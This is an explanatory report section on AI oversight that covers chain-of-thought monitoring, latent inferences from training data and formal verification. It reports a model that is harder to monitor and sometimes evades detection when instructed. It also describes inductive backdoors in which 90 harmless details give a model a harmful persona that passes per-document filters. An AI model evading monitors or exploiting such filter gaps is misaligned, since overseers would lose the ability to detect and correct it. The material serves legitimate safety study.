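The safeguard already shows signs of weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection when tests instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that only hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

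OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Some of this improvement could come from Astra revealing less, if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on its chain of thought.

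It is unclear why Astra became harder to monitor. One possibility is that more capable models need fewer written steps, and Nanda found in 2026 that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without any. Another is a change in architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped transformers. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard.

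*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found that looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than comparable models without loops, although running more loops made some open models harder to monitor on some tasks under stress tests.

### Facts inferred from scattered training data

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning steps cannot detect an inference the model made during training. Treutlein and colleagues studied such inferences in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They wanted to know whether removing every document that states dangerous knowledge would keep it out of a model, since other documents might still contain hints.

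In one experiment, researchers trained language models on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and one identified only as "City 50337". They then asked the models about the city without showing them the distances again or letting them write out their reasoning. The models could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

They also trained models on individual input-output pairs from an unknown function. For example, one document might show that the function turns 2 into 7, and another that it turns 5 into 16. The models could sometimes learn the algebraic rule from these examples without being told it, write it down (here it could be 3x + 1), and work backwards from an output to its input. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

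This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models could not combine a fictional marriage and a birthplace from separate documents unless they wrote out their steps. The difference may be that hundreds of documents about distances all depended on one unstated fact, that City 50337 is Paris. Learning that fact would make all of them easier to predict, so training could store it directly. In the marriage experiments, the model had to combine two stored facts when it received the question, and storing the result during training would not have improved its predictions.

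Researchers later found that models make similar inferences about themselves. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options in economic decisions. The models then described themselves as willing to take risks, although the training examples contained no such description.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also led by Betley, researchers trained a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music. Each detail was harmless and could have described many other people, but the model inferred whom they described together, adopted his persona and began giving harmful answers on other subjects. A filter that checks one document at a time would have passed all 90, just as a scanner that checks one skill at a time passes two skills that are dangerous only in combination. Developers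 can question a model after training to find out what it has inferred, but they have to know what to ask about.

### Whether symbolic parts would make systems verifiable

Some researchers want AI systems to come with proofs of safety instead of test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) lists three things such a proof needs: a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system will meet the specification in that model.

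Symbolic components make verification easier. Engineers can prove that no input will make a planner issue a certain command or a program open a certain file. They cannot yet prove anything comparable about the general behaviour of a large language model. If a hybrid system lets the network act only through a planner, a proof that the planner will never issue a command also shows that the whole system never will.

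But such a proof is about the planner's symbols, which may not match the world. Suppose a robot has the rule "never put a block where there is a hand", and engineers prove that its planner always follows it. If the network that interprets the camera image labels a hand as empty space, the robot can injure someone even though the planner followed the rule. The guarantee of physical safety is therefore only as reliable as the network's perception, which engineers have to test as they would test any other network.

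Writing the specification may be harder still. The ten forbidden patterns in Wang and colleagues' study of agent skills are precise enough for a simple program to check, but fewer than one in five matches were real risks, with rates from 5% to 45% depending on the pattern. Some false alarms occur because the scanner misclassified what a skill does, and others because the combination is harmless in context, as when a backup tool reads files and sends them somewhere. The patterns also miss any danger the researchers did not think of. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" would be far harder to specify than "do not both read files and send data out".

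A language model can help draft a specification, but people still have to check that the draft means what they intended. This is manageable for a payment system, whose designers decide what its terms mean. It is much harder for an agent that deals with the public, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

Formal guarantees are most practical when they restrict what a system can reach and don't require a definition of harm. A sandbox, software meant to confine a program to one part of a computer or network, can block all internet access whatever the program is trying to do, but engineers have to build it correctly. Marcus blames the Hugging Face attack partly on OpenAI's poor sandboxing and monitoring, and a sandbox is conventional software of the kind he elsewhere counts as symbolic.

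Restrictions can also block legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend isolating an agent's skills from one another, so that it can't combine file access in one skill with internet access in another. That would block leaks of this kind without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions, but it would also stop the agent from making a backup.
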